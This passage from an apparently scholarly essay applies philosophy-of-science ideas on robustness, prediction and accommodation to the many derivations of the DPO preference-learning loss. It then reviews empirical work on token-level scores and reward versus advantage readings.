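The example with three derivations avoids this objection because it treats the discovery of a derivation as the evidence, and that discovery is a fact about people, not a truth of logic. But the evidence then depends on how theorists search, so the example needed assumptions about their success with good and bad losses.

Lehtinen replies that standard theory assumes people already know every logical consequence of their beliefs, whereas real modellers do not and learn something when they complete a proof. He proposes two rules for updating a modeller's belief that some premise $X$ is needed for a result. The modeller should become more confident after deriving the result from a new set of premises that includes $X$, and less confident after deriving it without $X$. In the second case, the probability should drop to zero if the claim is only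 about that family of models.

The rules apply only when modellers seriously thought one of the discarded premises might be needed, because showing that a premise is irrelevant teaches them little if they already expected it to be. Repeating a derivation also adds no evidence, though repeating an experiment can.

Lehtinen's rule for strengthening belief is less secure than his rule for weakening it. A derivation without $X$ proves that the result doesn't need $X$. But unless the modeller regards the premises as competing explanations, it doesn't raise the probability that another premise is needed. If two premises each have an independent 50% chance of being needed, eliminating one leaves the other at 50%.

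Lehtinen also criticises Schupbach's requirement that $H$ make the new result nearly certain. He argues that modellers could be so confident only if they already expected the changed assumption not to matter, in which case they would learn almost nothing. But the result need only be nearly certain if $H$ is true. In the example where $H$ starts at 0.4, the overall probability of the new result is only 0.5 or 0.6 beforehand, so modellers can still learn from it.

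One problem for any such account is that a valid argument stays valid when an irrelevant premise is added. The Lotka–Volterra result still follows if we add "the moon is made of green cheese" to the model's premises. Lehtinen's second rule handles this case because the result also follows without that premise. The one-step regret derivation of DPO has a milder form of the same problem, because it subtracts the value of the prompt from both rewards and that value then cancels.

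Lehtinen and his critics disagree less than they first appear to, because he claims only that robustness can raise confidence, not that it makes confidence high. He also agrees with Orzack and Sober (1993) that a new derivation adds no observations. He argues that robustness brings empirical support only if there is a separate link to data. For example, scientists can check a climate model's results for past temperatures but not its projections of future ones. If both results depend on the same core, success with past temperatures gives some support to the projections.

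### The premises the DPO derivations share

*Derivational Robustness and Independence*, a reply to Harris's 2021 paper, describes a case very similar to DPO. Two models use different assumptions, $F_1$ and $F_2$, which share a part $G$ but also have a part of their own. Replacing $F_1$ with $F_2$ can show that the part specific to $F_1$ is unnecessary, but not that $G$ is, because $F_2$ also contains $G$.

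The reward and classification derivations of DPO differ on where labels come from, but both make the probability of a label a logistic function of the difference between two scores. This shared part is $G$, so changing the explanation of where labels come from does not test whether the logistic form is right.

The common part can be written as one general argument. Let $s(x,y)$ be any score for a response, and assume that

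$$p(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\big(s(x,y_w)-s(x,y_l)\big).$$

If the developer wants to maximize the average score $s$ minus the KL penalty, the algebra of the original derivation works for $s$ as it did for reward, and maximum likelihood gives the DPO loss. The score is the reward in the original derivation, the sum of token rewards in the token-level derivation, the advantage in the one-step regret version, and $\log(\pi_w/\pi_l)$ in the classification version.

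All four derivations are special cases of one argument, so their agreement is expected. As evidence, they are much closer to three derivations that succeed or fail together, which raised the probability from 0.2 to 0.27, than to three independent ones. Each step of the general argument's algebra can also be checked directly, so we don't need several examples to infer what the formula depends on.

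Cases where a derivation does not produce the DPO loss are also informative. Lehtinen gives the example of climate models that omit the rise in carbon dioxide. These typically fail to reproduce the observed warming of about 1°C, which is evidence that carbon dioxide matters. Similarly, Tang and colleagues' classification argument gives IPO with a squared loss and SLiC with a hinge loss. Changing the KL penalty also changes the formula. These results show that the DPO loss depends on both the logistic function and the KL penalty. Agreement among the four derivations could not show this, because all four use both.

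Having several derivations is still useful if nobody knows which account of the labels is true. As in Room A, a developer doesn't need to choose between accounts that lead to the same loss. Suppose there is a 30% chance that all the shared premises hold. If they do, there is a 50% chance that labellers choose by reward and, independently of that, a 20% chance that the data are independent draws. The reward derivation alone then has a 15% chance of applying. Adding the classification derivation raises the chance that at least one applies to 18%. Further derivations with the same shared premises could never raise it above 30%.

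This calculation would give zero if applied strictly, because all four derivations assume a model flexible enough to represent the best policy, and real language models are not. A defender of DPO has to argue that the premises are close enough to the truth for the conclusion to hold. Agreement among the derivations does not support that argument, because they share the false assumption. In Gopalan and colleagues' example, DPO makes the best of three responses less likely because the model is too limited, and this happens whether the score is treated as a reward, an advantage or the output of a classifier.

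## What a derivation found after the loss can show

DPO's inventors argued from a goal to a loss and then trained models with it. Many later theorists have started from the loss, often knowing how well it performs, and looked for premises that lead to it. Several such derivations add little to one another when they share most of their premises. Even a single derivation may support its premises or the loss, but how much depends on whether the theorist could have failed to derive the loss.

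### Prediction and accommodation

In *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, Dellsén (2025) says that a hypothesis accommodates data if someone designed it to fit them, and predicts data if it fits them without having been designed to. A hypothesis can therefore predict data that were already known. Astronomers knew of an oddity in Mercury's orbit decades before Einstein explained it, but philosophers often count it as a prediction of general relativity because Einstein seemingly did not use it to build the theory.

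A preference loss's formula needs to be considered separately from its performance, because only the performance is an observation. A theorist can design a derivation to reach a chosen formula without knowing whether models trained with it will do well.

In *TGDPO*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) wanted a version of DPO in which $\beta$ varies from token to token, depending on an estimate of each token's reward. They stated that form of the loss first and then looked for an optimisation problem that would yield it. To make the problem solvable, they assumed that the text before each token comes from the dataset, although in the original problem the model being trained generates it. They therefore fitted the derivation to the loss, but how well the loss would perform was still an open question. Models trained with it had win rates up to 6.2 points higher on AlpacaEval 2 and up to 4.3 points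 higher on Arena-Hard than the best competing method. Those results support the loss much more than the derivation, because anyone could have tried varying $\beta$ without the derivation.

Douglas and Magnus, in *State of the field*, describe a scientist who secretly gathers evidence, adjusts her theory to fit it, and then publicly predicts what she has already seen. Most people feel that she has exaggerated the support for her theory. That reaction makes sense only if predicting evidence supports a theory more than fitting the theory to known evidence does. Readers of machine learning papers face a similar difficulty when they try to tell whether a derivation came before the results, because a paper on a new loss usually presents the derivation first even if the experiments came first.

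### The risk of overfitting

*Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (Hitchcock and Sober, 2004) gives one explanation of why prediction might count for more than accommodation. Data contain noise as well as a pattern, and a curve that passes through every point fits both, so it will do badly on new data. The paper suggests that accommodation is a bad method only when nothing guards against overfitting.

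They imagine two modellers. Penny fits a curve to part of a dataset and uses it to predict the rest accurately. Annie fits her curve to all the data at once. If we know neither the curves nor how the modellers chose them, Penny's success is a reason to think that she avoided overfitting, and we have no such reason for Annie. But if both used a good safeguard against overfitting, we should prefer Annie's curve, because she fitted it to more data.

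One such safeguard, the Akaike Information Criterion, scores a model by the logarithm of the probability it gives the data, minus its number of adjustable parameters. If a model with 2 parameters has a log-probability of −20 and one with 10 parameters has −14, their scores are −22 and −24, so the simpler model scores higher despite fitting the data less well. Hitchcock and Sober argue that once we can calculate these scores, it no longer matters who predicted what. Douglas and Magnus disagree, because the criterion itself makes assumptions that a successful prediction helps to check.

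The case for Penny requires that her success be more likely if she balanced fit against simplicity than if she overfitted, which is plausible. It also requires that Annie's results be weaker evidence of such a balance, which is harder to defend. Suppose each modeller had a 50% chance of striking a good balance, and that Penny's success had probability 0.9 if she did and 0.3 if she did not. Her success then raises the chance that she struck a good balance to 75%. Suppose also that Annie's curve narrowly misses some of the points, and that this had probability 0.95 with a good balance and 0.1 with overfitting. Her chance then rises to 90%, and we should prefer her curve, even though it was fitted to all the data.

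The argument also does not apply straightforwardly to losses. Douglas and Magnus point out that it concerns the step from data to a pattern in the data, not the step from patterns to a theory. A theorist who recovers a published loss is matching an exact formula with no noise in it. A closer parallel is what the philosopher Peter Lipton called fudging, which means adjusting a theory or its supporting assumptions in unnatural ways until the known result follows. How often fudging misleads scientists is an empirical question, and the evidence so far does not show that theories that predicted their results deserve more confidence overall than theories built to fit known ones.

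### An advantage for accommodation

Dellsén argues that accommodation has an advantage over prediction, because accommodated data are more likely to be accurate, other things being equal. A scientist who has already made a prediction may have a motive to fabricate data or drop inconvenient measurements. Someone who collects data before there is a hypothesis to defend has no such motive, since they can design the hypothesis to fit the data.

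To turn this into a claim about hypotheses, Dellsén uses a rule by Richard Jeffrey for updating on uncertain data:

$$P_{\text{new}}(H)=P_{\text{old}}(H\mid D)\,P_{\text{new}}(D)+P_{\text{old}}(H\mid\neg D)\,P_{\text{new}}(\neg D).$$

Suppose a hypothesis has probability 0.8 if the data are accurate and 0.3 if they are not. If we are 95% sure that accommodated data are accurate and 85% sure that predicted data are, the hypothesis has probability 0.775 when the data were accommodated and 0.725 when they were predicted. Dellsén cites a meta-analysis of surveys in which 2% of scientists admitted to fabricating, falsifying or modifying data, and 14% said they knew of colleagues who had.

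Dellsén expects that in most cases prediction and accommodation both have advantages, with no obvious way to tell which are greater. For preference losses, the advantage of accommodation is probably small, because the benchmark results for a loss usually come from the people who proposed it, who had reason to hope it would win. A theorist who later builds a framework around those results had no part in producing them, but the inventors had predicted them before collecting them, so they are open to the same doubts as other predicted data.

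### The problem of old evidence

In Bayesian reasoning, evidence raises the probability of a hypothesis only if the evidence was uncertain beforehand. By 1915 nobody doubted the measurements of Mercury's orbit, so they already had a probability of 1 and could not change the probability of any theory. By this reasoning the orbit did not support general relativity, although physicists considered it strong evidence for the theory. Clark Glymour set out this problem of old evidence in 1980.

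A common reply, which Daniel Garber developed in 1983, is that physicists learned in 1915 that the theory entails the orbit. They had to do a calculation to find out. Like Lehtinen's account of derivations, this reply treats a completed proof as something people can learn from.

Suppose a physicist gives a new theory a 0.2 probability of being true. She expects the calculation to give a known orbit with probability 0.9 if the theory is true and 0.1 if it is false. When the calculation succeeds, the probability of the theory rises to 0.69. But suppose the theory's inventor could have changed it after each failure until it gave the right orbit, so that even a false theory would have succeeded with probability 0.8. The same result then raises the probability only to 0.22.

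A proof that a loss fits a certain framework can support the hypothesis that losses derived from that framework train good models, even when the loss is already known to perform well. It does so if the loss could easily have failed to fit. If bad losses fit the framework just as well, the proof adds almost no support.

### Recovering losses by choosing a prior

Karl Popper made a similar demand of scientific theories. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation*, he used falsifiability to separate science from theories he considered pseudoscience, such as Marx's account of history and Freud's psychology. A framework for losses can fail this test by being compatible with every loss anyone might propose.

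*Many of Your DPOs are Secretly One* recovers eight published losses from a single formula. It replaces DPO's reference model with a prior $\zeta$, which can be any distribution over responses:

$$L=-\log\sigma\left(\alpha\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\zeta(y_w)}-\alpha\log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\zeta(y_l)}\right).$$

The constant $\alpha$ plays the role of DPO's $\beta$. The derivation is the original one with $\zeta$ in place of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$.

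The framework's motivation comes from mutual information, which measures how much knowing the prompt reduces uncertainty about the response. If the same prior applies to every prompt, the average KL penalty is smallest when that prior is the model's own distribution averaged over prompts, and the penalty then equals the mutual information between prompts and responses. But none of the eight recoveries uses this prior. Even DPO's prior, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)$, changes with the prompt, so mutual information motivates the framework but doesn't help derive any of the losses.

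To recover a loss, the theorist finds the prior that makes the two formulas match. The table gives six of the eight. In it, $n$ is the number of tokens in a response, and $c$ and $\eta$ are constants.

| Loss | What it changes in DPO | Prior, up to scaling | Does the prior include the model in training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | nothing | $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ | no |
| DICE | uses the previous round's model as the reference | $\pi_{\text{previous}}$ | no |
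| R-DPO | adds a correction for length | $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{-cn}$ | no |
| Entropy-controlled DPO | raises the model's probability to the power $\eta$ | $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\pi^{1-\eta}$ | yes |
| TDPO | adds a KL term, summed over the tokens of each response | $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{-\text{summed KL}}$ | yes |
| SimPO | drops the reference model, averages over tokens and adds a target margin | $\pi^{1-1/n}$ times a factor for the label | yes |

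The other two, TIS-DPO and SparsePO, give tokens different weights, and their priors also include the model in training.

SimPO scores a response by its average log-probability per token. If a 10-token response has log-probability −20, the prior $\pi^{1-1/n}$ gives it −18. The difference is −2, the average per token. SimPO also subtracts a target margin $\gamma$, by which the preferred response has to win. To include this margin, the prior multiplies the probability of each preferred response by $e^{\gamma/2\alpha}$ and that of each rejected response by $e^{-\gamma/2\alpha}$. The prior therefore already contains the labels, although a prior normally describes what someone believes before seeing the data.

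The five priors that include the model in training cause a more serious problem. The derivation finds the best policy by holding $\zeta$ fixed, so its formula for that policy no longer follows if $\zeta$ changes whenever the model does. These recoveries match the published formulas, but they do not show that minimising the losses achieves the stated goal.

Matching a formula is also very easy. Take any score $u(x,y)$ for a response, and choose

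$$\zeta(y)\propto\pi(y|x)\,e^{-u(x,y)/\alpha}.$$

Then $\alpha\log(\pi/\zeta)$ equals $u$ plus a constant that cancels between the two responses, so any loss of the form $-\log\sigma\big(u(x,y_w)-u(x,y_l)\big)$ has a prior that recovers it. For instance, the prior $\zeta\propto\pi^2/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ gives the DPO loss with the sign of the margin reversed. The framework accommodates this reversed loss as easily as SimPO, even though the reversed loss trains a model to prefer the answers that people rejected.

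A derivation is easy to find once the loss is known because the theorist has many free choices. A prior has a separate value for every possible response, so a theorist can always find values that match the target. *Model Selection* makes a similar point about fitting curves, where the danger of overfitting grows with the set of hypotheses a modeller can choose from.

The framework does exclude IPO's squared loss and the additional training terms in CPO and ORPO, two variants that need no reference model. *Many of Your DPOs are Secretly One* notes that extra constraints could extend the framework to cover CPO and ORPO, but leaves those constraints out for lack of a principled reason. The framework therefore still rules out some losses, which gives it at least some content.

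The paper also proposes a new method, in which developers learn the prior together with the model, and proves that the lowest achievable loss is then no higher than with any fixed prior. But this is true of any added adjustable parameter, and a lower loss need not mean a better model. Suppose a model gives both responses the same probability and $\alpha=0.1$. A prior that makes the preferred response $e^{100}$ times less probable than the rejected one produces a margin of 10 and a loss of about 0.00005, although the model has learned nothing. The paper leaves experiments to future work, so the framework has not yet produced a tested loss.

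### Losses as logical formulas

Richardson, Srikumar and Sabharwal (2024), in *Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic*, translate losses into statements about which responses are valid. Let $p$ be the model's probability for the preferred response and $q$ its probability for the rejected one. They treat these as the probabilities of two independent propositions, which can be true or false in four combinations. A loss then counts each combination in favour of the winner, the loser, both or neither:

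| Preferred valid | Rejected valid | Weight | CPO | ORPO | cCPO | unCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | $pq$ | both | neither | winner | winner |
| yes | no | $p(1-q)$ | winner | winner | winner | winner |
| no | yes | $(1-p)q$ | loser | loser | loser | loser |
| no | no | $(1-p)(1-q)$ | neither | neither | neither | winner |

The loss is $-\log\sigma(\log(A/B))$, where $A$ is the total weight for the winner and $B$ the total for the loser. For CPO these totals are $p$ and $q$. For ORPO they are $p(1-q)$ and $(1-p)q$, so $A/B$ is the winner's odds divided by the loser's. If $p=0.2$ and $q=0.1$, the ratio is 2 for CPO and 2.25 for ORPO. The table leaves out the extra terms both methods normally use. The last two columns show new losses that Richardson and colleagues obtained by changing the entries for CPO.

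An older and stricter version of this logic describes a loss by a single formula. Every combination that makes the formula true counts for the winner, and every other combination counts for the loser. This allows only 16 ways to fill a column, and Richardson and colleagues prove that none of them gives CPO. The stricter logic could not express a loss that works, so they allowed combinations to count for both sides or neither.

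With that change, each of the four combinations has four options, which gives 256 possible columns. DPO involves four probabilities, two from the model and two from the reference model, so it has 16 combinations and $4^{16}$ possible columns, or about 4.3 billion. Richardson and colleagues call this an upper bound, since many columns produce meaningless or duplicate losses. They also prove that any two formulas can serve as the winner's and the loser's. Swapping CPO's two formulas, for example, produces a loss that rewards the rejected response.

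A few losses still did not fit. The variant DPOP has an extra term that keeps preferred responses probable. Its loss contains a squared probability, which the translation does not allow, so Richardson and colleagues treated the second copy of the probability as a new proposition. To account for SimPO's target margin, they invented a reference model with whatever probabilities produce that margin. They also set aside length normalisation and the outer function of the loss. A framework with this much freedom gives little reason to trust any particular loss it covers. The same is true of the theorem by Zhou and colleagues that connects losses to models of human choice.

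Richardson and colleagues conjecture more specifically that the most promising alternatives to CPO and ORPO are among 16 of the 256 losses. In these 16, the winner must get credit when only the preferred response is valid, and the loser must get credit when only the rejected one is. This requirement excludes the reversed version of CPO. The other two combinations, where both responses are valid or neither is, can each still take any of four options, which gives the 16 losses. Experiments could show that the conjecture is wrong.

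The logic also gives a reason to expect some of the 16 to do badly. The unCPO loss counts the case where neither response is valid as a success. If $p$ and $q$ are both 0.001, its ratio is about 1,000 and its loss is 0.001, so a model can lower the loss by making both responses improbable. With the same values, CPO's ratio is 1 and its loss is 0.69. A loss called cfUNL has the same flaw as unCPO. In training, both losses drove the probabilities of preferred and rejected responses towards zero, and Richardson and colleagues expected them to produce worse answers.

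The researchers tested four new losses against CPO by training a model with half a billion parameters on about 60,000 preference pairs. A separate reward model scored the answers. The two losses with the loophole did worst, with win rates of 46.0% for unCPO and 46.1% for cfUNL. A third, qfUNL, reached 48.9%, and cCPO did best with 52.0%. The ranking supports the prediction about loopholes, although the researchers had already seen the probabilities fall. It is weaker evidence that cCPO improves on CPO, because the win rate counts ties as wins and the researchers used the same reward model to help choose the training settings.

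### Hidden assumptions and redundant methods

Neither framework gives much reason to believe that the losses it covers are good, but both can show how losses are related. In R-DPO, for example, the prior does not include the model being trained, so the original derivation still applies. Its length correction is equivalent to DPO with a reference model that favours shorter answers. With $c=0.02$, the reference probability of a 200-token answer falls by a factor of $e^2$, about 7.4, relative to that of a 100-token one. A developer who already has DPO code can get R-DPO by changing the reference probabilities, and an experiment that treated the two as unrelated methods would be misleading.

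A derivation that recovers a loss only under extra assumptions can be just as useful. Both frameworks need an assumption about the data to reproduce SimPO's target margin. *Many of Your DPOs are Secretly One* assumes that no response to a prompt is preferred in one pair and rejected in another, which may hold when each pair contrasts a correct solution to a mathematics problem with an incorrect one. Richardson and colleagues make a weaker assumption, that preferences do not run in cycles and that the data never include all three comparisons among three ranked answers. Both assumptions fail when people rank answers A, B and C in that order and the data include every pair. SimPO subtracts the same margin $\gamma$ from all three comparisons. But if each response had a fixed adjustment to its score, and the adjustments differed by $\gamma$ between A and B and between B and C, they would differ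 by $2\gamma$ between A and C. So on such data, SimPO's target margin cannot come from any fixed prior or reward for single responses.

Richardson and colleagues found a similar gap in DPO. CPO and ORPO share one core rule, that the model should not treat the rejected response as valid unless it treats the preferred one as valid too. Adding a reference model to CPO gives DPO, but the translation also restricts which combinations count, and Richardson and colleagues describe these restrictions as "hard to justify from first principles". They suggest changing them to find new variants of DPO, which developers could train and compare with the original.

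## Where two readings of one loss predict different things

If two developers train a model with the same loss, data, optimiser and random seed, they get the same weights, apart from small differences that hardware can introduce. This is true even if one developer reads the log-ratio as a reward and the other reads it as an advantage. The two models will give the same answers and benchmark scores, so these results can't be evidence for either reading.

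The readings can still lead a developer to different decisions about how to use the learned function, how to change the loss for a new task and which data to collect next. They can also lead to different expectations about the same trained model, such as whether a low score for one token means the token is a mistake.

### Reward or advantage

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) studies how to use a function learned with the loss for RLHF reward models, not with DPO. Training fits a function $g(s,a)$, which scores each action $a$ in each state $s$, by applying the usual logistic formula to the difference between two total scores. With the same training code, $g$ approximates the reward if people choose by summed reward and the advantage if they choose by regret.

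The developer's next step depends on whether the loss is read as learning a reward or an advantage. A reward covers only the present step, so the developer needs reinforcement learning to find the actions that earn the most over time. An advantage already takes the future into account, so the agent can pick the highest-scoring action in each state without further training.

If training learns the advantage perfectly, both approaches produce the same behaviour. The best action in any state has an advantage of 0, and worse actions have negative advantages. An agent that treats advantages as rewards can earn at most 0 in total, and only by choosing a best action every time. Knox and colleagues prove that the same is true of any function whose maximum is 0 in every state.

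A learned function may not have this property, because adding the same constant to every score does not change comparisons between stretches of equal length. Suppose a robot is in a corridor with two cells. Cell A is next to the exit, cell B is one step further away, and every step has a reward of −1. Leaving from A and moving from B to A both have an advantage of 0. Moving from A to B has an advantage of −2, because it adds two steps to the robot's route out.

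If we add 1.5 to all three scores, the robot in cell A can leave for a score of 1.5 or move to B for −0.5, so a greedy robot still leaves. But if the scores are rewards, going from A to B and back earns −0.5 + 1.5 = 1, and the robot can repeat the trip forever, so the best policy never leaves.

The two approaches can therefore lead to different behaviour when the maximum is not 0 in some state and the task contains loops. An agent that maximises reward keeps going round a loop if its total reward is positive. If every loop has a negative total, the agent ends the task, even when it would do better to continue.

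### Simulations in gridworlds

Knox and colleagues tested this in 90 gridworlds, small simulated grids that an agent moves around. They generated the preferences from the regret model, so the advantage reading was correct by design. They varied the number of preferences (10, 100 or 1,000), the length of each stretch (one or two steps) and whether the choices were noisy, which gave 1,080 runs.

The greedy policy and the policy from the reward reading performed equally well in 1,005 runs. In 73 of the other 75, the highest loop total correctly predicted which would do better. Treating the function as a reward helped when it pushed the agent towards what the best policy did, whether staying or finishing, and hurt when it pushed the other way. In the remaining two runs, both policies were close to optimal.

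The researchers formed their hypothesis while analysing 90 gridworlds, apparently the same ones they used to test it. This overlap is less worrying than it would be for a fitted curve, because the hypothesis follows from the argument about loops and the researchers had little to adjust.

They also subtracted a constant from the scores in each state so that the highest became 0, and the two approaches then performed identically in all 90 gridworlds. They advise against doing this in practice, because it could change the best policy if people actually choose by reward.

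Their preferred remedy is to let the compared stretches continue after the task has ended, with a reward of 0 for each step spent waiting. In the corridor, a labeller could then compare two three-step routes. The first leaves at once and waits for two steps, and the second goes to B, returns to A and then leaves. Their advantages add up to 0 and −2. Adding 1.5 to each move but not to waiting changes the totals to 1.5 and 2.5, which puts the worse route ahead. Labels favouring the better route would contradict that order, so the data can now correct the constant. In 30 gridworlds, adding such comparisons moved the maxima closer to 0, though not all the way, and improved the policies from the reward reading.

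Knox and colleagues suggest that these results explain why RLHF can work well even if people judge by regret. They also apply the two readings to chatbots. RLHF usually trains a chatbot to maximise the score of its next reply, as if the conversation ended there. This is hard to justify if the score is a reward, since rewards should add up over a conversation. If the score is an advantage, it already accounts for later turns, so choosing the reply with the best score is correct. A developer who wanted to train on whole conversations would therefore need to add up the scores only under the reward reading.

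In DPO, nobody can add an arbitrary constant to the token scores, because the probabilities of the possible next tokens must sum to one. If $A(s,a)$ is $\beta$ times the log-ratio of token $a$, then

$$\beta\log\sum_a \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a|s)\,e^{A(s,a)/\beta} = \beta\log\sum_a \pi(a|s) = 0.$$

With a KL penalty, this condition is the counterpart of a maximum of 0. If a developer uses the token scores as rewards and keeps the same $\beta$ and reference model, the best policy is the DPO model. The two readings can therefore lead to different policies only if the developer changes the penalty or the reference model.

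### Three claims from the token-level reading

In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues drew three practical claims from their token-level derivation. They tested these claims on Pythia 2.8B, a small language model by today's standards, which they had trained with DPO to summarise Reddit posts.

One claim by Rafailov and colleagues was that DPO learns credit assignment, or which tokens made a response good or bad. Their main example was a summary of a post about a job offer. They changed the salary from \$38,000 to \$250,000 and the entry-level position to a management position. The token log-ratios were different at both changes and much the same elsewhere. They describe this evidence as qualitative and call for larger studies.

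The whole-response reading also allows this analysis, because a response's log-ratio is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios. Anyone could have computed the token log-ratios in 2023. But the whole-response reading gives no reason to expect them to mean anything individually, so the token-level reading suggested something new to look for.

A similar pattern can appear without DPO. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) compared token probabilities from Llama 3.1 8B under two prompts, one with a fact about the user, such as a preference for mornings, and one with an empty profile. The differences were concentrated on tokens related to that fact. Finding a similar concentration in a DPO model is therefore weak evidence that its token scores are advantages.

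Another claim concerned search. Some systems generate text by looking for continuations with a high reward, using a separate model to estimate the value of unfinished text. Rafailov and colleagues showed that with an optimal policy, this is the same as looking for the most probable text. When all the reward comes at the end, the probability of an unfinished response $z$ satisfies

$$\beta\log\pi^*(z|x) = \beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z|x) + V^*(x,z) - V^*(x).$$

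The last term is the same for every continuation of a prompt, so a more probable beginning has a better combination of value and reference probability.

Rafailov and colleagues tested this with beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the most probable partial texts at each step. GPT-4 compared the results with the dataset's preferred summaries on 256 prompts. Keeping five texts instead of one raised win rates by 10–15%. Keeping more lowered them and made the summaries much longer, which they see as a sign that the search was exploiting errors in the learned reward. Their equation alone doesn't explain the extra length, since adding a token can never make a text more probable.

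The original derivation implies the same equation. The probability of a beginning is the sum of the probabilities of all the complete responses that start with it, and the original formula gives each of those probabilities. In the earlier two-token example, the average exponentiated reward is 4 after token A and 2.5 over all responses. The probability of A is therefore 0.5 × 4/2.5 = 0.8, which matches the token-level derivation. Beam search also works with any language model, so measuring how much of the gain came from DPO would require running the same search on the reference model.

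The remaining claim was that preferred responses should often become less probable during training. It rests on an identity that holds for any two distributions over complete responses, so it doesn't depend on the token-level reading either.

### Later tests of token scores

Later examples of credit assignment were less encouraging. In one from *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025), DPO gave most tokens nearly the same score, with lower scores for some wrong tokens but no distinction between subtler differences. In *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) show a solution to a school mathematics problem in which DPO gave high scores to line breaks but not to important numbers. Single examples can't show how often either pattern occurs.

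The equation for unfinished responses gives a prediction that is easier to test at scale. Moving the reference term to the left shows that $\beta$ times the log-ratio of the beginning of a response equals the value of that beginning minus the value of the prompt. The log-ratios of the first halves of two responses should therefore give some indication of which response is better.

*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) measures how often models pick the preferred response from the full text or from only the first half. It compares DPO-trained models with ordinary reward models and with the paper's own method, TCRM, which trains the score at every token to predict the final score. The table shows the results for three sizes of Qwen3.

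| Model size | Text scored | Ordinary reward model | DPO | TCRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | full | 83.9% | 78.2% | 84.2% |
| | first half | 48.0% | 73.6% | 63.5% |
| 8 billion | full | 90.3% | 83.0% | 90.4% |
| | first half | 52.0% | 77.8% | 74.3% |
| 32 billion | full | 93.5% | 82.6% | 93.6% |
| | first half | 60.1% | 78.3% | 88.9% |

DPO did well on half-responses without being trained to score them, which is the best evidence so far that its token scores carry useful information. But it may have done well simply because its score is a sum over tokens. If good and bad responses differ throughout, half of the sum will usually rank them correctly. An ordinary reward model learns to give a score only after the last token, so it unsurprisingly does little better than guessing on half-responses.

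DPO was worse than ordinary reward models on full responses at every size. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied this gap in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* by training both kinds of model with the same data, loss and starting weights. The only difference was that one computed the reward from the log-ratio and the other from the network's internal representation of the text. The log-ratio version relied more on particular words, so it tended to do worse when the researchers paraphrased or translated the responses. But it did as well or better when the test moved from general instructions to mathematics or code.

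Razin and colleagues also show that a model can score answers well but fail to generate correct ones. They trained Pythia 1B to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. On new networks, its log-ratios were higher for the correct route 99.3% of the time, but the model never generated a correct route. A log-ratio measures change from the reference model, so a correct answer can have a high score and still be extremely improbable. For example, if a correct answer starts with a probability of one in a trillion and training makes it 20,000 times as probable, the model will still almost never write it.

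Finding individual mistakes is harder than ranking responses. ProcessBench tests whether a model can locate errors in step-by-step mathematics solutions. Its F1 score balances catching errors against accepting correct work. Nikulkov reports an average F1 of 43.2 for an 8-billion-parameter model trained with DPO and 44.9 for TCRM. A 72-billion-parameter model trained on labels for each step scored 78.3, though its size may account for part of the difference.

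Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, blame the training signal, because comparisons of complete responses don't determine how to divide the total reward among tokens. This seems to conflict with the token-level derivation, in which the optimal policy fixes every token's log-ratio. But that policy depends on the total rewards for all possible responses, and real data cover very few of them.

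In the two-token example, suppose people compare only AC with BD and prefer AC six times out of seven. Any policy that makes AC six times as probable as BD then minimises the DPO loss. One such policy chooses A 80% of the time, C after A 75% of the time, and D after B 50% of the time. Another chooses A 50% of the time, C after A 90% of the time, and D after B 15% of the time. A's score is positive under the first policy and zero under the second.

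To fix this, Gao and colleagues kept the log-ratio but trained it to predict, from each partial solution, whether the final answer would be correct. With a 0.6-billion-parameter model, the F1 score on ProcessBench rose from 27.8 with DPO to 39.1. Using the new scores as rewards for reinforcement learning also raised accuracy on reasoning problems from 14.0% to 16.3%. The log-ratio can therefore give better information about individual steps than it does after DPO training.

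Chen and colleagues also used DPO's token scores as rewards, with mixed results. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with two reinforcement learning algorithms. With PPO, the token scores gave an average accuracy of 48.0%, compared with 46.7% for a reward model that scored whole responses. With REINFORCE, the token scores gave 47.6%, compared with 48.6% for the whole-response reward model. A model built to estimate token-level Q-functions gave 52.6% with PPO and 53.3% with REINFORCE. Training the 3-billion-parameter model directly with DPO gave 49.0%, slightly better than using DPO's token scores as rewards in either algorithm.

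### Extending the loss and collecting new data

The token-level reading suggests giving some tokens more weight than others, which makes no sense if a whole response is a single action. *Se-DPO* (Zhao, Wang and Wu, 2026) sets these weights during training, using the size of each token's log-ratio and the reference model's uncertainty. Only 56% of the tokens with the largest scores early in training were still among the largest at the end. The paper argues that the noisy scores in earlier work reflect an early stage of training, because the ranking of tokens gradually approaches its final form. But any ranking must match its final form by the end, so this doesn't show that the final scores are accurate.

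With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, Se-DPO raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 40.8% to 50.6% and on Arena-Hard from 36.2% to 43.3%. On MT-Bench, which also tests instruction following, the average score fell from 8.2 to 6.9. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their loss only approximates the problem they derive it from.

The regret reading can also change which data a developer collects. RePO, the regret-based loss from Kim and colleagues, scores an unfinished solution partly by how its writer, another language model, would probably continue. It adjusts DPO's log-ratio by subtracting a term that measures how far the writer's later choices depart from the best policy. To calculate this term, developers need to record the probabilities that the writer gave to its own tokens, which they don't need for standard DPO.

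Kim and colleagues also tested a version without these records. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the records raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 55.5% to 60.1%. On GSM8K, the version without them did slightly better, at 91.1% against 90.6%.

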